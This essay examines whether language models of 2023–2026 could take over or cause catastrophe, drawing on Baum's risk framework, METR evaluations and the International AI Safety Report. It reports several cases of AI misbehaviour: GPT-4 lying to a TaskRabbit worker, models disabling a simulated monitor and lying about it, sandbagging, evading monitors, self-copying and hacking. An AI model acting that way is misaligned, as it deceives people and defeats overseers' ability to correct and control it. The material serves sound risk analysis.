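# Whether Current AI Language Models Are Capable Enough to Take Over or Cause a Catastrophe

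## What the question asks

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have disputed whether AI language models could take over the world or cause some other catastrophe. The British mathematician Alan Turing had already predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, gave a similar warning less than a decade later, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). For most of the time since, the worry was about hypothetical machines. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024), a risk analysis from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes language models as arguably the first real AI systems to make people worry about a takeover.

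Much of the argument has run at cross purposes, because people mean different systems by "current models" and different events by "taking over".

### From chatbot to agent

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It receives a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It then adds that token to the string and repeats the calculation many times to produce a letter, an essay or a computer program. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes a further stage in which developers reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct.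 The report also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the product built around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To make it act, developers surround it with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold for repairing faulty computer programs, for example, sends the model a description of the fault and a list of commands it may use, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the program's tests. The model produces text that names one of those commands. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model, which produces another command. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and can take it into account in its next attempt. The loop stops when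 the tests pass or the budget runs out.

A language model running in a loop like this is an agent, meaning it can take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. The same loop works with a web browser, a company's payment system or a laboratory's ordering page in place of the programmer's commands, so what an agent can affect depends a good deal on what people have connected it to.

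In 2023, few people who talked about ChatGPT were thinking of agents. OpenAI (2022) had introduced it as a model that "interacts in a conversational way" and offered it free as a research preview. It was a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training for dialogue, and more than a million people tried it in under a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Most people used both models in a chat window, where the model replied to each message and then did nothing until they typed again.

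Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a blog post by the economics writer Noah Smith, relied heavily on this fact. Smith argued that chatbots only talked, and only when a person told them to. They could not deal with a bank's computers or disguise their internet address unless engineers built them to do so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has very different expectations of language models, and in September 2026 he called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But he agrees with Smith about the early models, granting that those of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks.

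Those early models are a poor guide to the systems of December 2026, when the leading products are agents that work alone or in large teams and finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures this change using time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. The time horizon was 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about four minutes for GPT-4. The software blog emptysqua.re gives around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks.

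METR measured the 180-fold increase, from four minutes to 12 hours, on tasks that come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Agents do worse on messier work. The 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

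Finished projects give a better sense of what AI models can do. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents worked in parallel on the same files without active human intervention. They wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of $20,000, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check line by line. A team of agents had completed it in a little under two weeks, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

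Any answer therefore needs a date. When Baum concluded in 2024 that "current" language models fell well short of what a takeover might need, the best-known example was GPT-4. Even a few months can matter. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often lost track of their progress. By that September, a team of agents had worked on a single proof for most of two weeks. Proofs are a favorable case because software can catch each wrong step, but a reader who still relied on the February description in September would have been misled.

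### Takeover and catastrophe

A takeover here means that one or more AI systems gain control over the world's future and people can no longer shut them down or overrule them. An agent that broke into a company's servers and kept running there in secret would be a serious incident, and might count as what METR calls a rogue deployment, but it would not be a takeover, because people would still control the rest of the world. Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, loss of control, for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, even if those systems don't rule anything.

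Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems such as electricity or food supply. Baum studies "takeover catastrophe", in which AI systems gain control and then use it in a way that ruins or ends human life. Takeover and catastrophe can also occur separately. AI systems might in principle take control and treat people well, which Baum still considers momentous. A person could also cause a catastrophe by using a chatbot's help to make and release a deadly disease, without any AI system being in control.

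The definition does not require AI systems to hate humanity. In one of Baum's examples, AI systems built to maximise economic production automate the whole economy because that is the most productive arrangement, and most or all people starve.

Writers on the subject have mostly considered one of two stories. In one, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2014, a single system rapidly gains enormous abilities, perhaps by rewriting its own code or seizing other people's computing power. It defeats the people who try to stop it, suppresses any rival AI systems, and then pursues whatever objective it has. In Baum's deliberately strange version for language models, a system that aims to predict tokens as well as possible takes over the world and converts it into a giant factory for predicting tokens. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and a system with a more ordinary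 goal would take power in the same way.

In the other story, people lose control gradually, with no moment of conquest. Companies hand work to AI systems because the systems are cheap and good at it, and profits rise. The systems come to run more of industry, the armed forces and the infrastructure that everyone relies on. Eventually people can no longer remove them without causing severe breakdowns and suffering. Human oversight fades, the systems' behaviour grows erratic, and people lose access to the resources they need to survive. Baum traces this story to work by Paul Christiano in 2019 and Andrew Critch in 2021.

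The two stories require very different capabilities. A system that seizes power quickly has to beat intelligent opponents trying to switch it off, so it needs to plan, deceive and break into computers better than they can defend. In the gradual story, nobody is fighting the systems, at least at first, so they only need to be useful enough that managers and officials keep giving them more to run. Eventually, though, they must be able to keep the economy going without people. Evidence that a model is a poor strategist is therefore strong evidence against a sudden takeover but weaker evidence against a gradual one.

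### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Suppose a firm employs a bookkeeper, and at the end of the year all the money is still in the accounts. That doesn't by itself show that the firm is safe from embezzlement, because the money could still be there for several reasons. The bookkeeper may not know how to disguise a transfer. She may know how but would never do it. Or she may know how and be tempted, but the bank requires a second signature.

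The same distinctions apply to AI systems. Capability is what a model can do if it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance; the term describes behaviour and doesn't imply feelings or conscious wishes. Opportunity is what the model's access and the safeguards around it allow it to carry out. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as requiring sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a setting that gives the system access to things that matter, all together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the agents that AI companies use internally, sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Baum reduces the question to a formula that multiplies the chance that AI systems could take over by the chance that a catastrophe would follow if they could.

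No language model has taken over the world, but that doesn't show that none could. The models may be too weak, or they may be strong enough but have never behaved that way or have had too little access. The difference matters because these protections fail in different ways. A company can widen a model's access without changing the model, for example by connecting it to a payment system or cloud servers. A model that was harmless in a customer-service window could then reach much more. A gap in capability closes when a developer trains a better model or somebody finds a better way to use an old one. Researchers therefore test models directly, in settings where they can supply the access and instructions themselves and see what limits remain.

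The three are not fully independent. An agent that is good at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody gave it. Tests of capability can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. And when a criminal or a hostile state directs the model, the harmful intention comes from a person, so the model's own tendencies matter mainly because they affect whether it refuses.

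### Four questions and three answers

The dispute divides into four smaller ones. The first is about what existing models can do, as measured by tests and by their behaviour in the world. The second is about what the same models could do if people used them better, since a first test may not reveal everything a model is capable of. Researchers call the effort to bring out these capabilities elicitation. The third is about what a takeover would require. Nobody has ever observed one, and experts disagree about what it would take. The fourth is about what smaller catastrophes would require. A model far too weak to outmanoeuvre humanity might still be strong enough to help a few people do terrible damage, so showing that models cannot take over would not rule out these smaller catastrophes.

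The main positions differ on what keeps language models from causing a catastrophe. Smith argued in 2023 that they are the wrong kind of system, because producing text on request gives them no plausible way to end humanity. Baum argued in 2024 that the models of the day fell well short in ability, especially in planning, but that later ones might not. A third position is that models need to become only slightly more capable. Amodei's warning of September 2026 suggests this, though it concerns how soon the danger might come, not how large the gap is. AI was advancing at an accelerating rate, so Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, about as badly behaved as the one that had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet.

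## The view that language models are not the kind of system that could take over

Several critics, including Smith, thought language models were limited in principle. If they were right, more data and computing power would produce better chatbots but never a system that could take over.

Together, the critics' arguments make a serious case. To take control, a system would have to devise a plan that nobody had written down, carry it out, and revise it when people resisted. The critics held that language models only reproduce patterns in text, understand nothing about the world, cannot plan, and acquire no skill without human instruction. They also held that the models can only write and lack the general intelligence assumed in stories about rogue AI. Any one of these limits, if permanent, might be enough to rule out a takeover. Showing that none is permanent would not prove that any existing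 model could take over, only that the answer depends on how capable the models are.

### Pattern matching

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that string words together by probability, without regard to meaning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has similarly argued for years that a language model learns which words go together, not how the world works, so it breaks down when a situation differs too much from its training text. Fluent answers hide this problem because people usually judge each other's intelligence by conversation. Noahpinion compares this to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve, where anyone who sees the hand assumes there is an arm.

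In a 2023 talk, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström collected objections of this kind, including that language models only predict the next word or only multiply large tables of numbers. Häggström (2023), in *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, suggested asking whether the same argument would work against people. A brain is only cells passing signals, yet nobody concludes that people cannot think. Häggström also described a question that Google's model PaLM answered in early 2022. In the question, Trevor has driven to see "the mountain with all of the heads on it", and the model must name the capital of the next state to the east. PaLM identified the mountain as Mount Rushmore in South Dakota, named Minnesota as the next state to the east and answered St. Paul.

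Most people would call that reasoning if a person did it. But one good answer could be luck, and Häggström's comparison only answers arguments about what a model is made of. Researchers can test Marcus's version, because a model that relies on familiar wording should fail when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic. They have run that test many times on planning puzzles.

### Planning

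In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal under fixed rules. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University tested GPT-4 on puzzles of this sort, and it produced a correct plan about 12% of the time when it worked alone.

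They also disguised the puzzles. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so that "attack" might mean picking up a block. This makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of words, but GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised puzzles. This was good evidence for the pattern-matching view at the time, since a model that had worked out the logic should not have needed the familiar names. Kambhampati concluded that language models could suggest plans but that a separate program had to check them.

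Newer models do far better on much harder puzzles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study since extended to models of 2026, wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds. These went up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in the standard set from the earlier research. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that had won a track of the field's 2023 competition, up to 30 minutes per task. The disguised version replaced every name with a random string of characters.

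| System | Standard tasks solved, out of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 fits the old view, since it solved only a few tasks and failed those once they were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro does not, since it failed only 14 of the tasks it had solved before they were disguised. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the disguise, for instance by working out from the rules about pushing boxes on a grid that the game was Sokoban. This may explain some of its success, but it never recognised the other four kinds, and they account for only seven of the 14 failures.

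Results on the earlier puzzles vary more between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two recent models on Mystery Blocksworld. Without help, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. A language model graded the answers, a method that La Malfa and colleagues call brittle, so the low score may partly reflect the grading. When GPT-5.4 instead translated each problem into a formal language for a conventional planner to solve, the success rate rose to 100%. Kambhampati's advice to pair the model with other software therefore still looks sound, at least for some models. But the need for other software offers little reassurance about takeover, because an agent can use a planning program as easily as a person can.

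So the general claim that language models cannot plan is false, but their planning still has limits. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, and conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. Conventional planners also often need only seconds on a single processor, while the models need huge clusters of chips. More importantly for takeover, these puzzles come with complete rules and no opponent, and planning against people who hide information and fight back is a different skill. Baum's doubts about planning in 2024 concerned how far models fell short, not whether they could ever improve.

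### Skills that nobody taught

The best-known experimental case for a limit on what language models can do is *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, published in August 2024 by Sheng Lu and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath. An emergent ability is one that appears in large models but not smaller ones, without anyone having trained for it. Such abilities worried people because a dangerous skill might also appear without warning.

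Lu and colleagues suspected that many of these abilities were an illusion. A model can score well on a reasoning test for several reasons. It may follow the pattern of a few worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Many models, including ChatGPT, are also trained to follow instructions, and Lu and colleagues argued that this draws on the same mechanism even when the prompt contains no examples. A model may also reproduce an answer from its training text, or the task may need only a good command of language.

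The study tested language models with and without instruction training, and with and without examples in the prompt, to separate the effects of the two. It ran more than 1,000 experiments, testing 18 models on 22 tasks. The models ranged from 60 million weights to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. Without instruction training or examples, the models showed no sign of emergent reasoning. Where they beat chance, memory or skill with language could explain the result.

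Moul (2024), in *AI Models Like ChatGPT Do Not Pose An "Existential Threat" To Humanity*, discusses Social IQA, a test of common sense about social situations. Large models score better than chance on it, and earlier researchers had assumed that the models knew something about social life. Lu and colleagues attribute the scores to in-context learning.

The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), went much further, announcing that language models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe" because they cannot master new skills without explicit instruction. It said that companies could keep deploying them without safety concerns, apart from misuse, and that larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said the work showed that the fear of a model doing something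 unexpected, innovative and dangerous was "not valid".

The experiments do not support that step. They concern where certain abilities came from in models up to the size of GPT-3, and an ability is no less useful or dangerous because it requires a prompt. A model that can break into a computer only when prompted could be prompted by a criminal or by another model. In the planning system that La Malfa and colleagues built, one language model writes the prompts for others, and no person intervenes at any stage.

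The forecast about reasoning has also failed. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement on the planning tasks is likely due to specific training in reasoning. In fairness to the Bath and Darmstadt team, size alone may not have been enough. But the system with the new training is still a language model, so its improvement counts against the idea that language models as such cannot reason.

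Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, made a more careful claim in the same press release. She said the results did "not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence did not support the claim that complex thinking skills linked to particular threats emerge. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024.

### New mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a demanding test of whether models can go beyond what people have shown them, because there is no published proof to copy. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and innovative because it used ideas from a distant field. Human mathematicians improved on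 it within weeks. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far.

On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than standard methods provide is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She calls the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help, and says its citations are often irrelevant. But she also writes that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre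 code", unlike the ones that researchers in the field had used. Such a code represents information so that a few random checks will expose errors, and the choice of code is central to proofs of this kind.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate. A system that could only recombine familiar patterns should not have been able to produce this proof, unless "recombining patterns" also covers what human mathematicians do.

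Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it had much wider significance. He argued that AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. The project also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Few other fields have anything similar, and few have answers that a computer can check. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a spectacular success that did not carry over to much else.

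The point about guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, but it does not explain the Erdős result, which Litt described as autonomous. The point about checking is stronger. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI has overtaken the best people wherever it can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. If he is right, success in mathematics is weak evidence about some of the skills a takeover would need, such as political judgement, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. It is better evidence about hacking, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked.

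Deep Blue is also a reason not to take comfort in machines' lack of understanding, since it beat Kasparov without understanding chess in the human sense. A more philosophical objection has the same problem. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a real proof must give people insight, which the AI proofs have not yet done. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version would run to some 60,000 pages. The objection may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but for the question of takeover, it is hardly reassuring that AI systems can reach correct results by routes that people cannot follow.

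### Acting through text

In a 2023 post, Smith went through the ways humanity might die out quickly and asked how a chatbot could cause each one. He thought that nobody would be silly enough to let a chatbot's text launch missiles, and that text could not steer an army of robots. He said a terrorist who wanted instructions for a weapon could already find them with a search engine, and that a chatbot might talk people into destroying themselves, but so might a cult or a despot. He argued that if the world's weapons were that easy to set off, somebody would eventually set them off without AI.

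In response to the claim that a system must affect the physical world to be dangerous, Häggström argued that an AI system without robots can affect it by using people, which takes skill at social manipulation. In one of his examples, from tests before GPT-4's release, the model had to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

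Smith had partly anticipated this. He argued that a rogue model's first strange request would put everyone on guard, long before it persuaded anybody to help wipe out humanity. This is a good reply to the idea of an AI system that recruits willing accomplices, but it works less well if the people involved don't know what they are helping with. In a scenario Smith himself quoted, a laboratory makes dangerous proteins because it believes the order comes from a university, and nothing about the order looks strange. Still, Häggström's reply only removes a barrier in principle. He also quoted GPT-4's testers, who concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own.

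A simpler reply, which Smith later made himself, is that computer code is text. A program that moves money or shuts down a server is a string of characters, and a model that can write the program needs only a scaffold to run it. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), Smith calls his failure to see this "a big miss". He still thinks that he was right about the models of early 2023, and that he would have been right in general if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs" (large language models).

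The "only text" argument holds only insofar as AI systems still depend on people for physical work. Smith points out that to do without humanity, a system would have to control mining, chip-making, data centres and robot manufacturing, and that robotics is still rudimentary. This makes a world run by machines without people unlikely in the near future. Dependence on people offers less protection against a system that keeps people working for it, or against attacks on the software that farms and food factories rely on.

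### General intelligence

Finally, Smith argued that fears about artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do everything people can, did not apply to language models. The models of 2023 could not do physics or play Go, and engineers had to build separate systems for such tasks.

That gap has narrowed a great deal, since general-purpose language models now write software, solve planning puzzles and prove theorems. Their abilities are still uneven in ways that would be odd in a person. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 85% of problems about arranging meetings but only 5% of problems about planning a trip, although Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% of the trip problems. This unevenness supports Marcus's claim that the Riemann proof does not amount to general intelligence. But a takeover might not require general intelligence. It would require certain skills, which a model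 could have while being very bad at many other things. Unevenness would matter if a model lacked one of those skills, but a later model or an extra tool could supply it.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that he did not think machines were trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He does not believe in a permanent barrier to takeover, and added that machines were not yet superintelligent but presumably would be eventually. His main complaint was that people who predict extinction never explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone.

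In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) criticises sceptics who keep revising what would change their minds. He recalls that 20 years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both had happened by September 2026. His criticism is fair to anyone who said such things were impossible and then dismissed them when they happened. But these events were meant as warning signs, which can appear well before a system is strong enough to take over.

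Smith has changed his mind more than most. He now most fears that a terrorist will use AI to design and release deadly viruses, though he still thinks a robot army is unlikely to exterminate humanity soon. In September 2026, Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* called for making sceptics "properly scared".

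## The view that current models fall short but later ones might not

If nothing about language models rules out a takeover for good, it matters how far the existing ones fall short, and Baum's 2024 risk analysis is the fullest attempt to assess this. It lists what an AI system might need in order to take over, and compares that with what researchers had found about language models on each point.

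### Seven characteristics and a formula

The first six characteristics come from Bostrom's 2014 list of what a single system would need to take over rapidly. The seventh covers whether a system that could take over would do so, with catastrophic results.

- C1, intelligence amplification: the system can increase its own abilities, for example by running on more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code. Each gain may make the next one easier.
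- C2, strategizing: it can plan for distant goals in a complex world where intelligent opponents resist. This requires some awareness of its own abilities and theirs.
- C3, social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception, distraction or coercion.
- C4, hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws despite human opposition, for instance to escape its developers' restrictions or seize computing power.
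- C5, technology research: it can lead the development of new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance, that help it defeat people.
- C6, economic productivity: it can earn money to buy what it needs, or automate so much of the economy that people are no longer necessary.
- C7, dangerous goals: pursuing its goals would lead the system to take over and cause a catastrophe, either as its aim or as a side effect.

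Baum combines them in a formula:

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk that a particular AI system, or group of systems, causes a takeover catastrophe. P_T, the probability that it is able to take over, depends on the first six characteristics. P_K, the probability that it would cause a takeover catastrophe if it were able to, depends on its goals. If a model had a 1 in 100 chance of being able to take over, and a 1 in 2 chance of doing so catastrophically if it could, the risk would be 1 in 200. These numbers are only illustrative. Baum gives none, because the theory is too uncertain to support them.

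The formula also doesn't specify how the six capabilities combine into P_T. They support one another, so a simple average would be misleading. A system that is good at deceiving people can trick an employee into revealing a password, which makes hacking easier, and one that earns money can pay for research. Baum warns that the listed characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover, but finds it difficult to imagine one without significant strategizing.

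Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, put numbers into a similar formula. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They also ran 400 simulated cases, in which a model succeeded only if it completed a harmful task without another AI model noticing. Models with higher combined scores succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro succeeded more often, which Huang and colleagues link to how well each model evaded the monitor.

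This supports treating capability as only one factor in the risk. But it cannot show how close any model is to a real takeover, since nobody knows what score a takeover would require. The monitor was also an older model, GPT-4.1, and a stronger one might have caught more.

### The models of 2023 and 2024

Baum found some sign of all six capabilities in the language models of the day, but large gaps between what the models could do and what a takeover might need. The most prominent gap was in strategizing. The evidence included GPT-4's failures on planning puzzles and on a simple test by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob", and suggested using a noun, a verb and another noun. GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which it reversed to "Survive to both need we". To do better, a model has to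 consider the end of the sentence before it writes the beginning.

Some models produced text about avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, both of which would help with almost any larger goal. Baum thought the models might only have been repeating patterns from their training text.

A 2022 experiment gave early evidence of intelligence amplification. Language models wrote a million programming problems with solutions, and training on these made the models better at programming. But the models improved themselves in only one subject, and the main advances came from companies that invested in computing power, hardware and software. Baum wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if existing models were doing most of the work of developing new ones.

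In hacking and technology research, the models could help a security expert look for weaknesses or a chemist with an experiment, but they did not run attacks or research programmes on their own. They could also be unreliable. Meta took its scientific model Galactica offline after three days because it tended to make up false science.

The models seemed better at social manipulation. Aidan O'Gara designed a game in which one player secretly kills the others while they try to identify the killer. Language models could win, and more advanced ones won more often, though the game is much simpler than real social life. The models could also write fluently while missing the point. When asked how to manage the creation of a new universe, ChatGPT gave advice that would have suited a small business.

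Language models helped some people work faster, especially less skilled workers, but the companies that sold them were losing money. Baum thought the models might earn some income that could help with a takeover, but that they were probably poorly suited to running an economy without people.

The seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, was harder to judge. Even the goal of predicting text might be dangerous, as the example of the token-predicting factory suggests. But a model that knows only patterns in text might have no notion of a world to seize. Baum found limited comfort in this, since a model with so little understanding probably could not take over anyway. This ignorance would keep both P_T and P_K low in the formula, so a model that understood the world better might be more dangerous on both counts.

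Baum concluded that the probability of current models being able to take over was "low—perhaps very low", but gave three reasons for not setting it to zero. The models might have undiscovered abilities, though this seemed unlikely after all the attention they had received. It was also unclear which capabilities a takeover requires. Finally, models might be hiding their abilities to appear safe, which is difficult to rule out for any AI system.

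Baum was less confident that future models would fall short. Deep learning, the method behind language models, seemed to have fundamental limits, and high-quality training text would run out by 2026, according to one projection. But experts disagreed about those limits, and existing models had already surprised people. Baum also thought a takeover might be more likely to come from language models combined with other software than from language models alone, because the other software could supply what the models lacked.

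### The test of GPT-4

Most of the studies behind Baum's analysis covered one ability at a time. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested takeover ability more directly by checking whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the setup. The testers put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether such a program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included:

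- tricking a particular person with a phishing message
- installing an open-source language model on a new server
- making sensible plans, including identifying the main weaknesses in its own situation
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit for simple jobs

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes, who led the team testing the model, explains how much help it received. The team had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as its web browser, following its instructions on where to click and describing what was on the page. Sometimes a person chose the most promising of several options the model produced. Sometimes a person corrected a mistake, such as an invented fact, to find out whether the model would then succeed or had a deeper problem with reasoning. The team wanted to estimate the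 most the model might be able to do, assuming somebody would soon fix its simpler faults.

In one test, GPT-4 persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a captcha by claiming to have a vision impairment. The false answer was not a random error, because GPT-4, prompted to reason out loud, had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. But the testers had set the task, and a person was operating the browser. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone when a task called for it, but weaker evidence that it could have done the whole job alone.

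GPT-4 did worse on phishing. It identified the need for an email linking to a fake website, but it took the steps in the wrong order and had not built the website. Barnes said its approach was more like a blog post warning potential victims than the work of a scammer. Overall, the testers found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Security experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

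The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, that is, train it further on the tasks where it failed. They also did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require tests with both fine-tuning and the final version. The negative result therefore applied to somewhat weaker versions than the one OpenAI released.

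Barnes argued that somebody should check AI systems before they become dangerous, which was the reason to test even a model that few people thought could take over. In Barnes's view, most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide to use them, whereas an agent that seeks power can continue without anyone's decision. Barnes wanted checks even before a company trained a much larger model, because using a dangerous model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

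The team set its threshold well below takeover, asking whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if nobody tried to stop it. In a later METR report, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) give another reason to watch for this ability, which is that once a system can copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, it may become much harder to put limits on what else it can do.

Barnes also noted that a model's abilities might be very different a year later even if the company didn't change the model, because people would build better tools for it. By the time of the interview, plug-ins already let the model browse the web without a person in between.

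### The judgement of February 2026

Nearly three years after the GPT-4 test, Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about much stronger models. They found early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Their list of capabilities overlaps with Baum's but focuses on escaping human control. It includes autonomous planning, deception, persuasion, understanding what people believe, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight and self-replication.

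Some of the evidence was worrying. In a laboratory test, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that certain tasks might be tests. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in tests, so its good behaviour there is less reassuring.

Other evidence pointed to severe limits. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they could not work autonomously for as long as a takeover would probably require. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. Outside such setups, models could not reliably complete important steps in self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

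The strongest part of the argument is that, to escape control, a system would have to combine several capabilities, in sequence, over a long time and in the real world. Bengio and colleagues judged that "this level of integration and robustness is beyond current systems". When models behaved in worrying ways in the laboratory, they usually failed in basic ways or were detected.

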